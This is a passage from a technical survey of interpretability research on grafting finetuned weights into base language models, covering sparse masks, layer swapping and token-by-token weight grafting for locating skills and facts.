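Copying only some of the weights can show which changes a skill needs, which adding a whole task vector cannot do because it changes every weight at once. The grafts in this section use the same selection of weights for every input, while later experiments change the selection from token to token. Some of these grafts copy a few thousand individual weights, and others copy whole layers.

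### Finding a mask

Panigrahi and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 100 million weights, on 13 text-classification tasks. These included judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they looked for the mask γ that gave the lowest loss on the task's examples while copying at most s weights:

minimise L(θ_base + γ∘τ) subject to ‖γ‖₀ ≤ s

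Here ‖γ‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. Gradient descent works by small steps, and an entry that must be exactly zero or one cannot take a small step. The researchers therefore gave each weight a real number S and used the sigmoid function, σ(S) = 1/(1 + e^(−S)), to turn it into a value between zero and one. They also began with a preliminary mask γ₀, which marks the weights that finetuning changed most. The full mask is

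γ = γ₀∘(1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ₀)∘σ(S)

For a weight in the preliminary mask, the entry is 1 − σ(S), so raising S removes the weight from the selection. For any other weight, the entry is σ(S), so raising S adds it. Every S starts low enough that σ(S) is close to zero, which makes γ almost equal to γ₀. The optimizer takes 100 steps on S while the base and finetuned weights stay fixed. Stopping this early keeps the mask close to γ₀ and therefore sparse. In the main experiments, the preliminary mask contained one weight in 100,000, and the final mask at most one in 10,000, or fewer than 8,500 weights.

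### How much a small region recovers

With 4,096 training examples per class, the finetuned models averaged 92.0% on single-sentence tasks, and the grafted models 91.3%. On two-sentence tasks, the averages were 84.3% and 80.9%. Every graft kept at least 95% of the finetuned model's score, but that percentage includes whatever the base model could already do. The table gives results for four tasks, with three ways of choosing 0.01% of the weights.

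| Task | Finetuned | Optimised mask | Fisher mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News (news topics) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The scores are accuracies, except for QQP, which uses F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Random masks a hundred times larger did hardly any better, so the last column is probably close to the base model's own score. Taking that column as the baseline, the optimised masks recovered all of the finetuning gain on SST-2, 94% on AG News, 91% on QNLI and 88% on QQP.

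The Fisher mask, which selects the weights to which the base model's predictions are most sensitive, shared only about a tenth of its weights with the optimised mask and did much worse on three of the four tasks. Copying the most-changed weights without optimisation also worked poorly at this size. The optimised regions were mainly in the middle layers and in the value matrices, the first feedforward matrix and the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale activations.

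GPT-2 needed a region of 0.05% of its weights, and RoBERTa needed 0.03% when Panigrahi and colleagues raised the training set to 50,000 examples per class. The choice of optimizer had a larger effect on whether a skill fit into a few thousand weights. These models used plain stochastic gradient descent. Models finetuned on one task with AdamW contained no sparse region that performed well, unless training also penalised the total size of the weight changes.

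### Calibration and overlap between tasks

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives an answer 80% probability. Calibration error is measured by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Grafting reduced this error from 7.5 to 2.5 percentage points on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on two-sentence tasks. The finetuned models had been overconfident in their wrong answers. On the four tasks in the table, the grafts had an error of 2.2 points, while LoRA adapters with 0.05% to 0.4% as many trainable weights as the full model had errors of 7 to 9 points. The small number of weights therefore does not by itself explain the improvement.

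Grafts also did better than finetuned models on unfamiliar data. A model finetuned on QNLI scored 62.1% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, while its graft scored 80.1%. The graft seems to leave out patterns specific to the QNLI examples that the model learned during finetuning. Because the two behave differently outside the training task, the graft is not a compressed copy of the finetuned model.

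To compare regions, Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks together and fitted a separate mask for each, this time with an empty preliminary mask. The regions overlapped very little, though related tasks shared slightly more weights. Grafting one region mostly helped its own task and closely related ones. Sometimes the benefit went only one way. For example, the region for MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, helped with QQP, but the QQP region did not help with MRPC. Combining the regions of several tasks retained about 70% of the gain on those tasks, and ten more steps of mask optimisation raised this to about 80%. AdamW also produced separate regions in this experiment, without any penalty. The researchers speculate that training on several tasks encourages separate regions to form.

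### Masks with a sparsity penalty

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, simplified the search. They dropped the preliminary mask and added a penalty on the size of the mask itself:

minimise L(θ_base + σ(S)∘τ) + μ‖σ(S)‖₁

The L1 norm ‖σ(S)‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry must now lower the loss by enough to offset the penalty it adds, so sparsity no longer depends on stopping early. After optimisation, the researchers rounded every entry to zero or one. On twelve language tasks, masks with 1% of RoBERTa's weights recovered about 99% of finetuned performance. These masks recovered more of the performance than the earlier ones, but they select a hundred times as many weights.

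For most pairs of tasks, the two masks shared less than 5% of their weights. Two random masks of this size would share about 0.5%, so low overlap alone is weak evidence that tasks occupy separate regions. The four sentiment tasks are more informative because some pairs shared over 10%, and finetuning had changed the shared weights in almost exactly the same direction.

The "stitching" step adds the masked task vectors to the base model, averaging them where masks overlap, and needs no scaling coefficient. The resulting twelve-task model averaged 75.9%, compared with 67.5% for adding whole task vectors with a tuned coefficient and 81.1% for twelve separate models. On eight image tasks with the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, the corresponding scores were 79.9%, 70.1% and 90.5%. Leaving out most of each task vector therefore reduced interference considerably. The merged image model differed from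 its base in only about 7% of its weights.

### Swapping whole layers

A much coarser method copies whole layers. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, used it to improve a model's maths performance in languages with little mathematical training data. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on English maths problems to make a "maths expert". They separately finetuned the same model on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese to make "language experts", using no maths data.

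The researchers first tried keeping only the largest weight changes in each row of the maths expert. To perform as well as before, it had to keep 70–80% of its changed weights, far more than the sparse masks for classification. Choosing weights by location worked better, as the maths expert kept its gains when they reset its first five and last two layers to their base values. Earlier research had linked these outer layers to converting between languages and an internal representation close to English, so the researchers replaced them with layers from the language expert. Both experts came from the same base model, which makes their layers easier to combine than blocks from unrelated models.

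The table shows average accuracy on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Each merged score covers the nine pairings of three language experts with three maths experts. Averaging means taking a weighted mean of the two experts' weights throughout the network, using the best of several mixing ratios.

| Language | Base | Language expert | Maths expert | Averaging | Layer swapping, default settings |
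|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 38.5% |

Layer swapping beat both experts in Swahili and Telugu by more than two points. In Bengali and Japanese, where the maths expert was already stronger, the default settings did worse than the maths expert alone. Choosing the best of several layer boundaries raised Bengali to 38.7%, slightly above the maths expert, but Japanese reached only 40.1%. For Swahili, training one model on both datasets averaged 32.1%, about the same as swapping, but the best swapped model scored 37.2% and the best jointly trained model scored 32.8%.

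Bandarkar and colleagues expected a layer from one expert to work badly on activations from the other, so they designed a transition zone of averaged layers at each boundary. It brought no statistically significant benefit. They attribute this to finetuning being too short for the experts' activations to diverge, and still expect a transition to help after longer training.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025), a follow-up, compared several ways to combine the same two kinds of training. The experiments started from four instruction-tuned models and tested them in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Average accuracy was 19.0% before this training. Training on a mixture of both datasets raised it to 20.4%. Alternating between the datasets, with the outer layers learning only from one and the middle layers only from the other,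 raised it to 21.0%. Layer swapping raised it to 21.5%, only about one point more than mixing the datasets.

Bandarkar and Peng also trained only the parts of each expert that the merged model would keep, and froze the rest. The merged model scored 20.4%, about a point below ordinary layer swapping, even though this method should have wasted less training. Apparently, changes that are later discarded in the merge can improve how the remaining weights are trained. A layer's finetuned values may therefore be useful on their own even though training that layer alone would not have produced them.

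### Sufficiency and necessity

These experiments can answer two separate questions about a region. Let A(γ) be the score of the base model after a graft with mask γ. The region is sufficient for a behaviour if grafting it restores the finetuned score:

A(γ) ≈ A(1)

where 1 is the mask that copies everything. It is necessary if grafting all the other changes does not restore the behaviour:

A(1 − γ) ≈ A(0)

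The mask 1 − γ copies all finetuned weights outside the region into the base model, which is the same as taking the finetuned model and resetting the region to its base values.

In the four-weight model from the first section, copying w₂ produced 3 of the 4.5 points of change, and copying the other three weights produced none. So w₂ was necessary but not sufficient for the full effect. The reverse can happen when a network learns the same thing twice. Suppose a model computes max(w₁, w₂) · x and finetuning raises both weights from 0 to 1. Copying either weight alone restores the whole behaviour, and resetting either one alone changes nothing, so each weight is sufficient but not necessary.

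The sparse grafts of Panigrahi and colleagues test whether the copied weights are sufficient for a skill. The reset experiment with the maths expert showed that the middle layers were sufficient and the outer ones unnecessary, but not whether the outer layers alone would also have been sufficient. Bandarkar and Peng reset each set of layers in turn and tested the model on English maths problems. Finetuning had raised average accuracy from 78.4% to 80.1%. Resetting the first eight and last four layers left it at 79.8%, while resetting the layers between them reduced it to 78.9%. The middle layers were therefore nearly sufficient and mostly necessary for the gain, although it was only 1.7 points.

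### Moving a span of layers from a reasoning model

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied layer grafts to reasoning. They collected six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion weights from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families. Each set contained a base model, an instruction-tuned version as the host and a reasoning-trained version as the donor. The graft overwrote consecutive layers in the host, including any changes instruction tuning had made there.

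To choose which layers to graft, the researchers adapted a method for mapping the human cortex. They recorded activations at 11 points in every layer while the models processed 87 maths problems (MATH-87), and calculated how similar the activations were at each pair of points. They then used a dimension-reduction method to convert these similarities into one coordinate per layer. They grafted the longest run of layers whose coordinates differed strongly between the base and reasoning-trained models. This run covered 15–35% of the network.

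Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on MATH-87, 4.2 on AIME 2024, a harder competition, and 5.1 on AIME 2025. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.8–5.6, 1.8–6.6 and 1.2–9.1, but they reflect only the variation among three runs on the same problems. The next table gives single-run accuracy on 413 other problems from the set that MATH-87 came from.

| Model set | Host | Host with graft | Donor |
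|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 85.5% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

In the Qwen and Llama sets, where the donor was much more accurate than the host, the graft closed only 10–21% of the gap. The grafted spans improve reasoning but do not give the host the donor's full ability. In the Ministral sets, the donor was little better than the host or slightly worse, so copying the donor's accuracy cannot alone explain the graft's effect there.

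Lee and colleagues then kept the width of each graft fixed and moved it through the network two layers at a time. The chosen span beat the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and grafts that did not overlap it lowered accuracy on average. With the chosen span, hosts still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for grafts elsewhere. Spans centred on the largest weight changes scored 7.1 points lower than the chosen span on average, and spans centred on the largest changes in the activation similarities, without the dimension reduction, scored 4.9 points lower.

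Reasoning-trained models write longer answers, and the grafted hosts did too, so length could have explained the improvement. The researchers tested this by making ungrafted hosts continue whenever they stopped early. On AIME 2024, this lowered Qwen 14B's score from 13.6% to about 11%, while the graft raised it to 22.2%. On MATH-87, however, forcing answers to the shorter of two lengths worked better than the graft in two of the five models tested.

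A span of layers can do better than the average position without being the best one. In a separate test with OLMo 3 7B, the researchers copied seven-layer spans from its reasoning-finetuned version into the base model. The base model alone solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 problems. Copying layers 8–14, the span they had been studying, raised this to 41.7, but copying layers 22–28 raised it to 44.7. Ten of the 13 positions gave some improvement, so useful changes were evidently available in many parts of the network.

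A medical model gave the clearest case of layers that were sufficient to transfer much of a skill but not necessary for it. The model scored 73.0% on medical exam questions, while its parent, an instruction-tuned model, scored 63.2%. Copying layers 13–18 from the medical model into the parent raised the parent's score to 69.6%, closing about two thirds of the gap. Copying the parent's layers 13–18 into the medical model did no measurable harm. Its score rose to 73.8%, a change well within the margin of error.

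### Whether an optimised mask finds a skill or builds one

Optimising a mask is a form of training. It uses labelled examples and adjusts a very large number of choices to lower the loss, so a successful sparse graft may be a solution that the optimizer assembled from parts of the weight difference. A two-weight model shows that copying part of the difference can produce a function that neither original model computes. Suppose y = (w₁ + w₂)x, and finetuning changes the weights from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The base and finetuned models both output zero for every x, but copying only w₁ into the base model gives y = x.

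The sparse masks allow enough choice to encode the training labels. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to copy takes about 125,000 bits, while a two-class training set with 4,096 examples per class has only 8,192 one-bit labels. The grafts' accuracy on test examples shows that the masks do more than encode those labels, but a newly built solution could also generalise. When Panigrahi and colleagues started from the base model and trained only the weights in the QNLI region, accuracy reached 87.4%, compared with 84.7% for the graft, so further training can build a solution in that region.

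The failure of random masks shows that an arbitrary set of a few thousand finetuned weights is not enough. But because these masks were not optimised, their failure cannot show whether mask optimisation finds a skill already present in the finetuned weights or creates it by choosing which weights to copy. The failure with AdamW is more relevant, because it shows that mask optimisation cannot make a working sparse graft from just any weight difference. However, that failure may have another explanation, which is that AdamW spreads its changes too evenly for any small selection to be strong enough. A more direct control would run the same mask optimisation on the weight difference from an unrelated task. If the resulting graft worked equally well, this would show that the skill came from optimising the mask.

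Masks chosen without the task's labels give better evidence. In a data-free version of their method, He and colleagues kept the 5% of weights that finetuning had changed most. The merged twelve-task model averaged 73.4%, only 2.5 points below the version with optimised masks. Most of its performance therefore did not depend on mask optimisation, although this version kept five times as many weights.

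He and colleagues also fitted masks on substitute datasets for three finetuned versions of GPT-2 XL and merged the selected weights. On ARC, a set of science questions, the merged model scored 46.7%, close to the specialist's 47.2%. The other two tests support the method less. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score fell from 48.8% to 38.8%. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the specialist itself scored 27.3%, and guessing would score about 25%, so there was little skill to locate.

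On QNLI, the graft and the finetuned model gave the same answer, right or wrong, on 88.9% of test questions. With accuracies of 88.0% and 84.7%, they would have agreed on only about 76% if their errors had been independent. This suggests that the graft preserves part of the finetuned model's own solution, though any two competent models will tend to fail on the same difficult questions.

Whole-layer grafts largely avoid the objection because they leave little to choose. Picking one of 13 positions takes less than four bits of information, and Lee and colleagues selected their spans from activations, without using graft accuracy. They narrowed the Llama span by hand because the usual threshold would have replaced almost half of the network. Position sweeps can therefore show that the location of a graft matters without raising the suspicion that the selection was trained to succeed. But they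 locate a skill much less precisely, since each span contains hundreds of millions or billions of weights, most of which may have nothing to do with the skill.

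## Switching weights at single words to find where a fact is retrieved

A mask that stays the same for the whole text can show which weights a skill needs, but not at which word the model uses them. Suppose finetuning teaches a model that Keanu Reeves starred in a film with Meryl Streep. The model may add this information to its representation of "Keanu Reeves" as soon as it processes the name. Or it may process the name as before and retrieve the co-star only when it has to produce the next word. Nief and colleagues (ICLR 2026) designed dynamic weight grafting to distinguish these possibilities by switching between base and finetuned weights from token to token within one sentence.

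### Replacing activations and replacing weights

Researchers often search for facts inside a model with activation patching. They save the activations at some layer and token in one run, then insert them at the same place in another run. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, the inserted activations contained the information needed for that answer. But the residual stream at any layer is the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added, so patching the stream replaces the outputs of all those blocks at once. The patch therefore cannot show whether the patched layer retrieved the fact or only passed on what an earlier layer had retrieved.

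Patching can also remove information that a later step needs. For example, inserting the base model's stream into the finetuned model at the last word of the sentence can make the model lose the fact for different reasons, depending on the layer. In an early layer, the patch may erase the information that attention uses to choose what to fetch from earlier words, while in a late layer it may erase what attention has already fetched.

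A model with two blocks shows how replacing weights differs. Its stream starts at 1, and each block multiplies the stream by a weight and adds the product back to the stream. Finetuning changes the first weight from 1 to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The base model's stream goes from 1 to 2 to 4, and the finetuned model's goes from 1 to 4 to 8.

| Change to the base model | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
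| Insert the finetuned stream after block 1 | 8 |
| Insert the finetuned stream after block 2 | 8 |
| Insert only what block 2 added in the finetuned model | 6 |
| Swap in block 1's finetuned weight | 8 |
| Swap in block 2's finetuned weight | 4 |

Both patches at block 2 raise the output, although finetuning never changed that block. The block added more in the finetuned model only because it received a larger input. Swapping its weight has no effect, which rules it out as the source of the change. A weight swap changes only what a block computes from the stream that reaches it.

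Weight swaps still include indirect effects. Swapping block 1's weight raises the output by 4, but block 1 itself adds only 2 more than before. Block 2 adds the other 2 because it reads a larger stream.

### Choosing weights for each token

Dynamic weight grafting uses the same mask formula as the grafts in the previous section, except that the mask now depends on the token's position t:

θ_t = θ_base + γ_t∘(θ_ft − θ_base)

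In position grafting, the simplest version, γ_t is all ones or all zeros, so each token passes through either the whole finetuned model or the whole base model. In component grafting, the mask selects particular matrices at particular tokens, such as the feedforward matrices of the last few layers at the final word.

The stream at token t then changes from layer to layer as

h_t^(ℓ) = h_t^(ℓ−1) + F^(ℓ)(h_t^(ℓ−1), K_t^(ℓ), V_t^(ℓ); θ_t)

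where F^(ℓ) stands for everything that the two blocks of layer ℓ add. K_t and V_t contain the keys and values of all tokens up to t, which are the outputs of the key and value matrices. Leaving out normalisation, the key and value of token s are

k_s^(ℓ) = W_K,s^(ℓ) h_s^(ℓ−1)

v_s^(ℓ) = W_V,s^(ℓ) h_s^(ℓ−1)

The subscript s on the matrices means they come from the model chosen for token s, even if a later token t uses the other model. Nief and colleagues run the network separately for each token and keep the keys and values in memory, as language models normally do when generating text.

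Suppose a model processes "Reeves" with finetuned weights and a later word with base weights. At the later word, the base model's query matrix helps determine how much to draw from "Reeves", but the key and value for "Reeves" come from the finetuned model. Information at one token can reach later tokens only through keys and values. Grafting finetuned weights in at the name therefore tests whether finetuning puts information there that the base model can use. Grafting them in at the last word instead tests whether finetuned weights can find the fact from the base model's representation of the name.

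### The film experiments

Nief and colleagues created three datasets, each with 1,000 film records. Each record contained the names of two actors and the film's title, genre, year, setting, main character and box-office takings. One dataset had real actors in invented films, another had invented actors in invented films, and the third had real films with shuffled casts. For each record, they filled in five templates resembling short encyclopedia articles and five shorter ones, including questions with answers. After they excluded some examples with tokenization problems, each dataset had just under 10,000 training texts.

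They finetuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on this material. The Gemma model was already instruction-tuned, so "base" here only means the model before it learned about the films.

The main test used sentences such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". The researchers counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. They chose this lenient measure because the sentence allows other continuations, such as "the", and because a name can begin with different tokens ("Rob" or "Robert").

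The table shows the sentence under each graft, assuming the finetuning data paired Reeves with Streep in an invented film. The accuracies are for the dataset with real actors and invented films.

| Condition | Words processed with finetuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Near zero in all four models |
| Finetuned | All | 100% in Gemma |
| First entity only | "Keanu Reeves" | 28% in GPT-2 XL, the strongest model here |
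| Last token only | "with" | 53% in Gemma |
| First entity and last token | "Keanu Reeves", "with" | Equal or close to the finetuned model in all four |
| Everything except both | "starred in a movie" | Near zero in all four |

The model recovers almost everything it learned when it uses finetuned weights at the name and the last word, and weights never trained on the fact at the words in between. It recovers almost nothing when only the words in between get finetuned weights. Finetuned weights at the name and the last word are therefore enough together, and the model needs them at one of these positions at least.

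In this sentence, "with" is both the last token and the preposition that goes with "starred", so the graft might work because of the word's meaning rather than its position. To test this, the researchers also asked who starred in a movie alongside the actor and had the model continue an answer that began "An actor named". The last word, "named", is neither a preposition nor part of the relation between the actors. The results were similar, which suggests that the position matters. The model predicts the next token at the last position, whatever word is there.

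### Enrichment and recall

Nief and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of two pathways to the same fact. In the enrichment pathway, the finetuned layers add information about the co-star to the stream at the actor's name, and attention at a later word retrieves it. This works even with base weights at the last word, so the model must have had the general ability to extract such information before finetuning. In the recall pathway, the name carries no new information, and the finetuned weights at the last word retrieve the co-star from the ordinary representation of the actor.

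Each pathway alone was weaker than the two together, and their strength varied between models. Two further conditions help to show how. One used base weights only at the first entity, and the other used them only at the last token.

| Model | Size | Layers | Last token only | Everything except the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | Weak | Well above the other three |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 32 | Weak | Near zero |
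| Gemma 1.1 | 2.2B | 18 | 53% | Near zero |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2B | 16 | Much stronger than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia | Near zero |

In the last column, the graft covers every token except the last, including the actor's name, yet three of the four models almost never produced the right co-star. On this sentence, enrichment without a finetuned last token seems to work usefully only in GPT-2 XL, where a graft at the name alone still succeeded in only about a quarter of cases. In the other models, the information added at the name helps mostly when the last token also has finetuned weights.

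GPT-2 XL and Pythia also did much better with finetuned weights on everything except the name than with finetuned weights on only the last token. The words "starred in a movie" evidently help when the name has not been enriched. Nief and colleagues suggest that the models can extract the relation at these words and pass it to the last token, but they did not test this. They also suggest that the newer models have more expressive attention, which allows stronger recall. The four models also differ in depth, training data, activation functions and many other respects, so the comparison cannot identify the cause.

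Recall could be weak even when it counted as successful. In five randomly chosen sentences, Gemma with only the last token grafted ranked the correct name among its top five predictions four times, but first only once. In one sentence the correct token, "Uta", had a probability of 0.8%, while "John" had 90%. In another, "Heather" had 3.5% and "Ly" 92%. Grafting the last token apparently makes the model answer with a name, but often the wrong one. Gemma's 53% therefore means that the right co-star was a leading candidate in about half the cases, not that the model would have given the right answer.

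The pattern was similar for real actors, invented actors and shuffled casts. Nief and colleagues expected more of a difference, because a model already knows something about real actors but has to learn about invented ones. They describe the shuffled casts as a test of overwriting existing knowledge. But the test sentences do not name the film, so the new co-star competes with the actor's real co-stars without contradicting them.

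The main finetuning runs caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new material. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a learning rate ten times lower, no weight decay, and extra training text from web pages and film reviews. The pattern remained, but each pathway was weaker on its own. Some of the redundancy between enrichment and recall may thus come from training the models intensively on a small set of repetitive sentences.

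To test less artificial text, the researchers finetuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five paraphrases of each. Grafting the name and the last token again recovered nearly all of the finetuned performance, and grafting everything else did no better than the base model. Each pathway alone recovered less than it had with the synthetic films, so they reported top-50 accuracy as well as top-5. Gemma could have been trained on text about some of the films before their release, and twenty articles is a small sample. The experiment supports the main result for the two positions together, but is weaker evidence that either can work alone.

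### Separating the task from the fact

Finetuning on these texts teaches a model both particular facts and the kind of answer the sentences call for. A graft at the last token transfers both. To find the weights that retrieve the fact itself, Nief and colleagues trained a "task" model and a "relation" model. The task model learns from sentences of the right kind but never learns the relations under test, whereas the relation model does learn them. Any effect of copying weights from the relation model into the task model should then come mainly from the facts.

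One version of this experiment uses the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on a relation in one direction often fails to learn it in the other. Berglund and colleagues, and separately Allen-Zhu and Li, showed this in 2023. A model may learn that Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage, yet be unable to continue "Nicolas Cage starred in a movie with". Nief and colleagues trained the task model on many paraphrases that always put the first actor before the second, and the relation model on paraphrases in both orders. Both models were trained on the same kinds of sentences about the same people, but only the relation model learned to go from the second actor to the first. This comparison is better controlled than one between a finetuned model and its base, which differ in everything that finetuning taught.

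The researchers then swapped components at the last token. Copying only a layer's attention output matrix, O, changes how attention in that layer adds information to the residual stream, but not how it selects that information.

In Gemma and Llama, the two models with effective recall, copying the feedforward blocks and O worked nearly as well as copying the feedforward blocks and the whole attention mechanism. Copying O and the feedforward blocks in just the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. Copying the feedforward blocks without O reduced top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The other attention matrices made little difference because the task model had already learned how to gather information for sentences of this form.

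Nief and colleagues had expected one of the two feedforward matrices to matter more, either the first, which reads from the stream, or the second, which writes to it. Combining O with either matrix recovered some of the performance, but good performance required both matrices. They conclude that finetuning changes O so that it triggers a lookup in the late feedforward blocks, which then supply the name.

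This explanation fits the results, but O may matter for another reason. The relation model's O and feedforward matrices were trained together, so its feedforward blocks may work poorly with another model's O even if its own O contains nothing about the actors. In Gemma, copying only O and the feedforward blocks worked better than copying the full layers. A component's score therefore depends on how well it works with its neighbours as well as on the information it contains.

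Another experiment combined weights from three models: the base model, a task model trained on different actors and films, and a relation model trained on the tested ones. At the last token, the second half of the layers used the task model's attention, but the relation model's O matrix and feedforward blocks. The researchers tried different components of the task model at the actor's name. Using its attention there gave a top-5 accuracy of 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Adding its O matrix raised accuracy further, while using its feedforward blocks gave about the same accuracy as using only base weights at the name.

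The task model was never trained on the tested facts, so the improvement at the name cannot come from stored information about the co-star. The model's attention seems to prepare any actor's name for this kind of question. Grafting the whole finetuned model at a name may therefore improve the answer partly through this general preparation, and only partly through enrichment with new information about that actor.

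The emphasis on late feedforward blocks differs from an earlier result by Geva and colleagues (2023), who found that disabling attention harmed the retrieval of facts more than disabling feedforward blocks did. But disabling attention stops the last token from gathering information from earlier tokens, while replacing the attention weights with those of the task model leaves attention working. Both results can be true if retrieving a fact requires attention but not attention weights trained on that fact.

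### Patching activations between models

Finetuning can also improve an existing skill without adding facts. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to follow things described in the prompt. Their test describes the contents of seven boxes in statements like "The apple is in Box F", then asks the model to continue "Box F contains the". Picking one of the objects at random is right 14% of the time.

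The study compared the original LLaMA-7B with three finetuned versions. Vicuna was trained on user conversations, while Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with ordinary finetuning. Although arithmetic has no obvious connection with boxes, training on it raised accuracy on the test from 66% to 82%.

The researchers first looked for the attention heads that LLaMA uses for the task. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. They replaced the signal between pairs of heads with activations from a scrambled version of the problem and kept the connections whose disruption most reduced the probability of the right answer. They then removed heads that contributed little, which left a circuit of 72 heads. Some heads collect information about the structure of the text, and others find the position of the relevant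 object. A third group passes that position to the end of the sentence, where the last group uses it to retrieve the object's name.

To test the circuit of 72 attention heads, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with that head's average output. They then used the same 72 heads in the finetuned models.

| Model | Full model | Same 72 heads | Share of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
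| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. The 72 heads clearly remain important after finetuning, but the last column makes their contribution to the improvement look larger than it is, because LLaMA already had most of the accuracy. Goat's version of the original circuit accounts for 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained, and FLoat's version accounts for 6. The feedforward blocks also kept their finetuned weights in this test, so these gains may not come entirely from the heads.

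When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat for circuits from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original heads. The additional heads performed the same functions as the existing groups. They therefore argue that finetuning strengthened the base model's existing mechanism, partly by adding heads, rather than replacing it.

To find which step had improved, the researchers introduced cross-model activation patching, which takes activations from a different model on the same input. Ordinary patching usually takes them from the same model on a different input. The researchers ran Goat or FLoat on a problem, saved the outputs of one group of heads, and inserted them into LLaMA while it worked on the same problem. Patching in the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA's accuracy to that of the finetuned model, and patching in the outputs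 of the heads that pass on the object's position also produced a large gain. The patches worked without any translation between the models, which suggests that finetuning had kept their internal representations compatible.

However, this does not show that finetuning improved the fetching heads' own weights. As in the two-block example, a head can produce better output because it receives better input. The gain from patching the position heads suggests that at least some of the improvement happened before the fetching step, and Prakash and colleagues suspect that both the added heads and better encoding in the shared ones contributed. The patched heads also included some outside the original 72, because they came from the larger circuits of Goat and FLoat. Grafting only the fetching heads' finetuned weights into LLaMA could separate these possibilities. If its accuracy stayed near 66%, the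 improvement would have to depend on changes elsewhere.

The two studies support different accounts of what finetuning does, but they also examine different kinds of learning. In entity tracking, the prompt contains the answer, so the model only needs to use an existing mechanism better. In the film experiments, the model has to get the fact from its weights. The base model's existing abilities matter there too, because enrichment without finetuned weights at the last token works only if the base model can already extract a relation from an enriched name. Prakash and colleagues tested one task and three finetuned models, and they say more tasks and models are needed to learn how often finetuning reuses existing mechanisms.

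### Limits of the film experiments

All four models that Nief and colleagues tested have fewer than three billion weights, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019. Recall and enrichment differed greatly among these models, so there is little basis for guessing how far a much larger model would rely on each.

The facts were also simple. Each question required a single step from one actor to another, and the sentences closely resembled the training texts. A question about the birthplace of an actor's co-star would require the model to retrieve the co-star and then use that to find the birthplace, and the model might not retrieve the co-star at the last token.

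The researchers tried only a few of the possible grafts. If each word of "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" is one token, position grafting alone allows 2⁷, or 128, combinations. Switching four components separately in each of Llama's 16 layers, at each token, would give 448 switches and about 10¹³⁵ combinations. Other sets of weights might also be sufficient to retrieve the fact, and some effects might cancel each other in the grafts the researchers tried.

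Mixing weights can also disrupt a model's predictions. With some grafts, the most likely next tokens were punctuation marks or common words such as "the". Nief and colleagues suspect that the model falls back on general word frequencies when the two sets of weights work badly together. A low score is therefore harder to interpret than a high one, because the graft may either lack the fact or contain it in a form that the rest of the model cannot use. Mixing does not always cause this problem, since grafting just the name and the last token succeeded even though the model switched weights twice within a sentence.

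Top-5 accuracy adds a sharp cutoff. In one Llama example, the correct token, "Lindsay", came sixth with a probability of 2.4%, just behind "Alexander" with 2.5%. This counted as a complete failure, although even the highest-ranked name had only 9.3%. The researchers also measured the rank of the correct token, which avoids the cutoff, but both measures depend only on the model's predictions for the next word, so a model could have information about the co-star that affects neither.

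## Moving skills between models with a common ancestor

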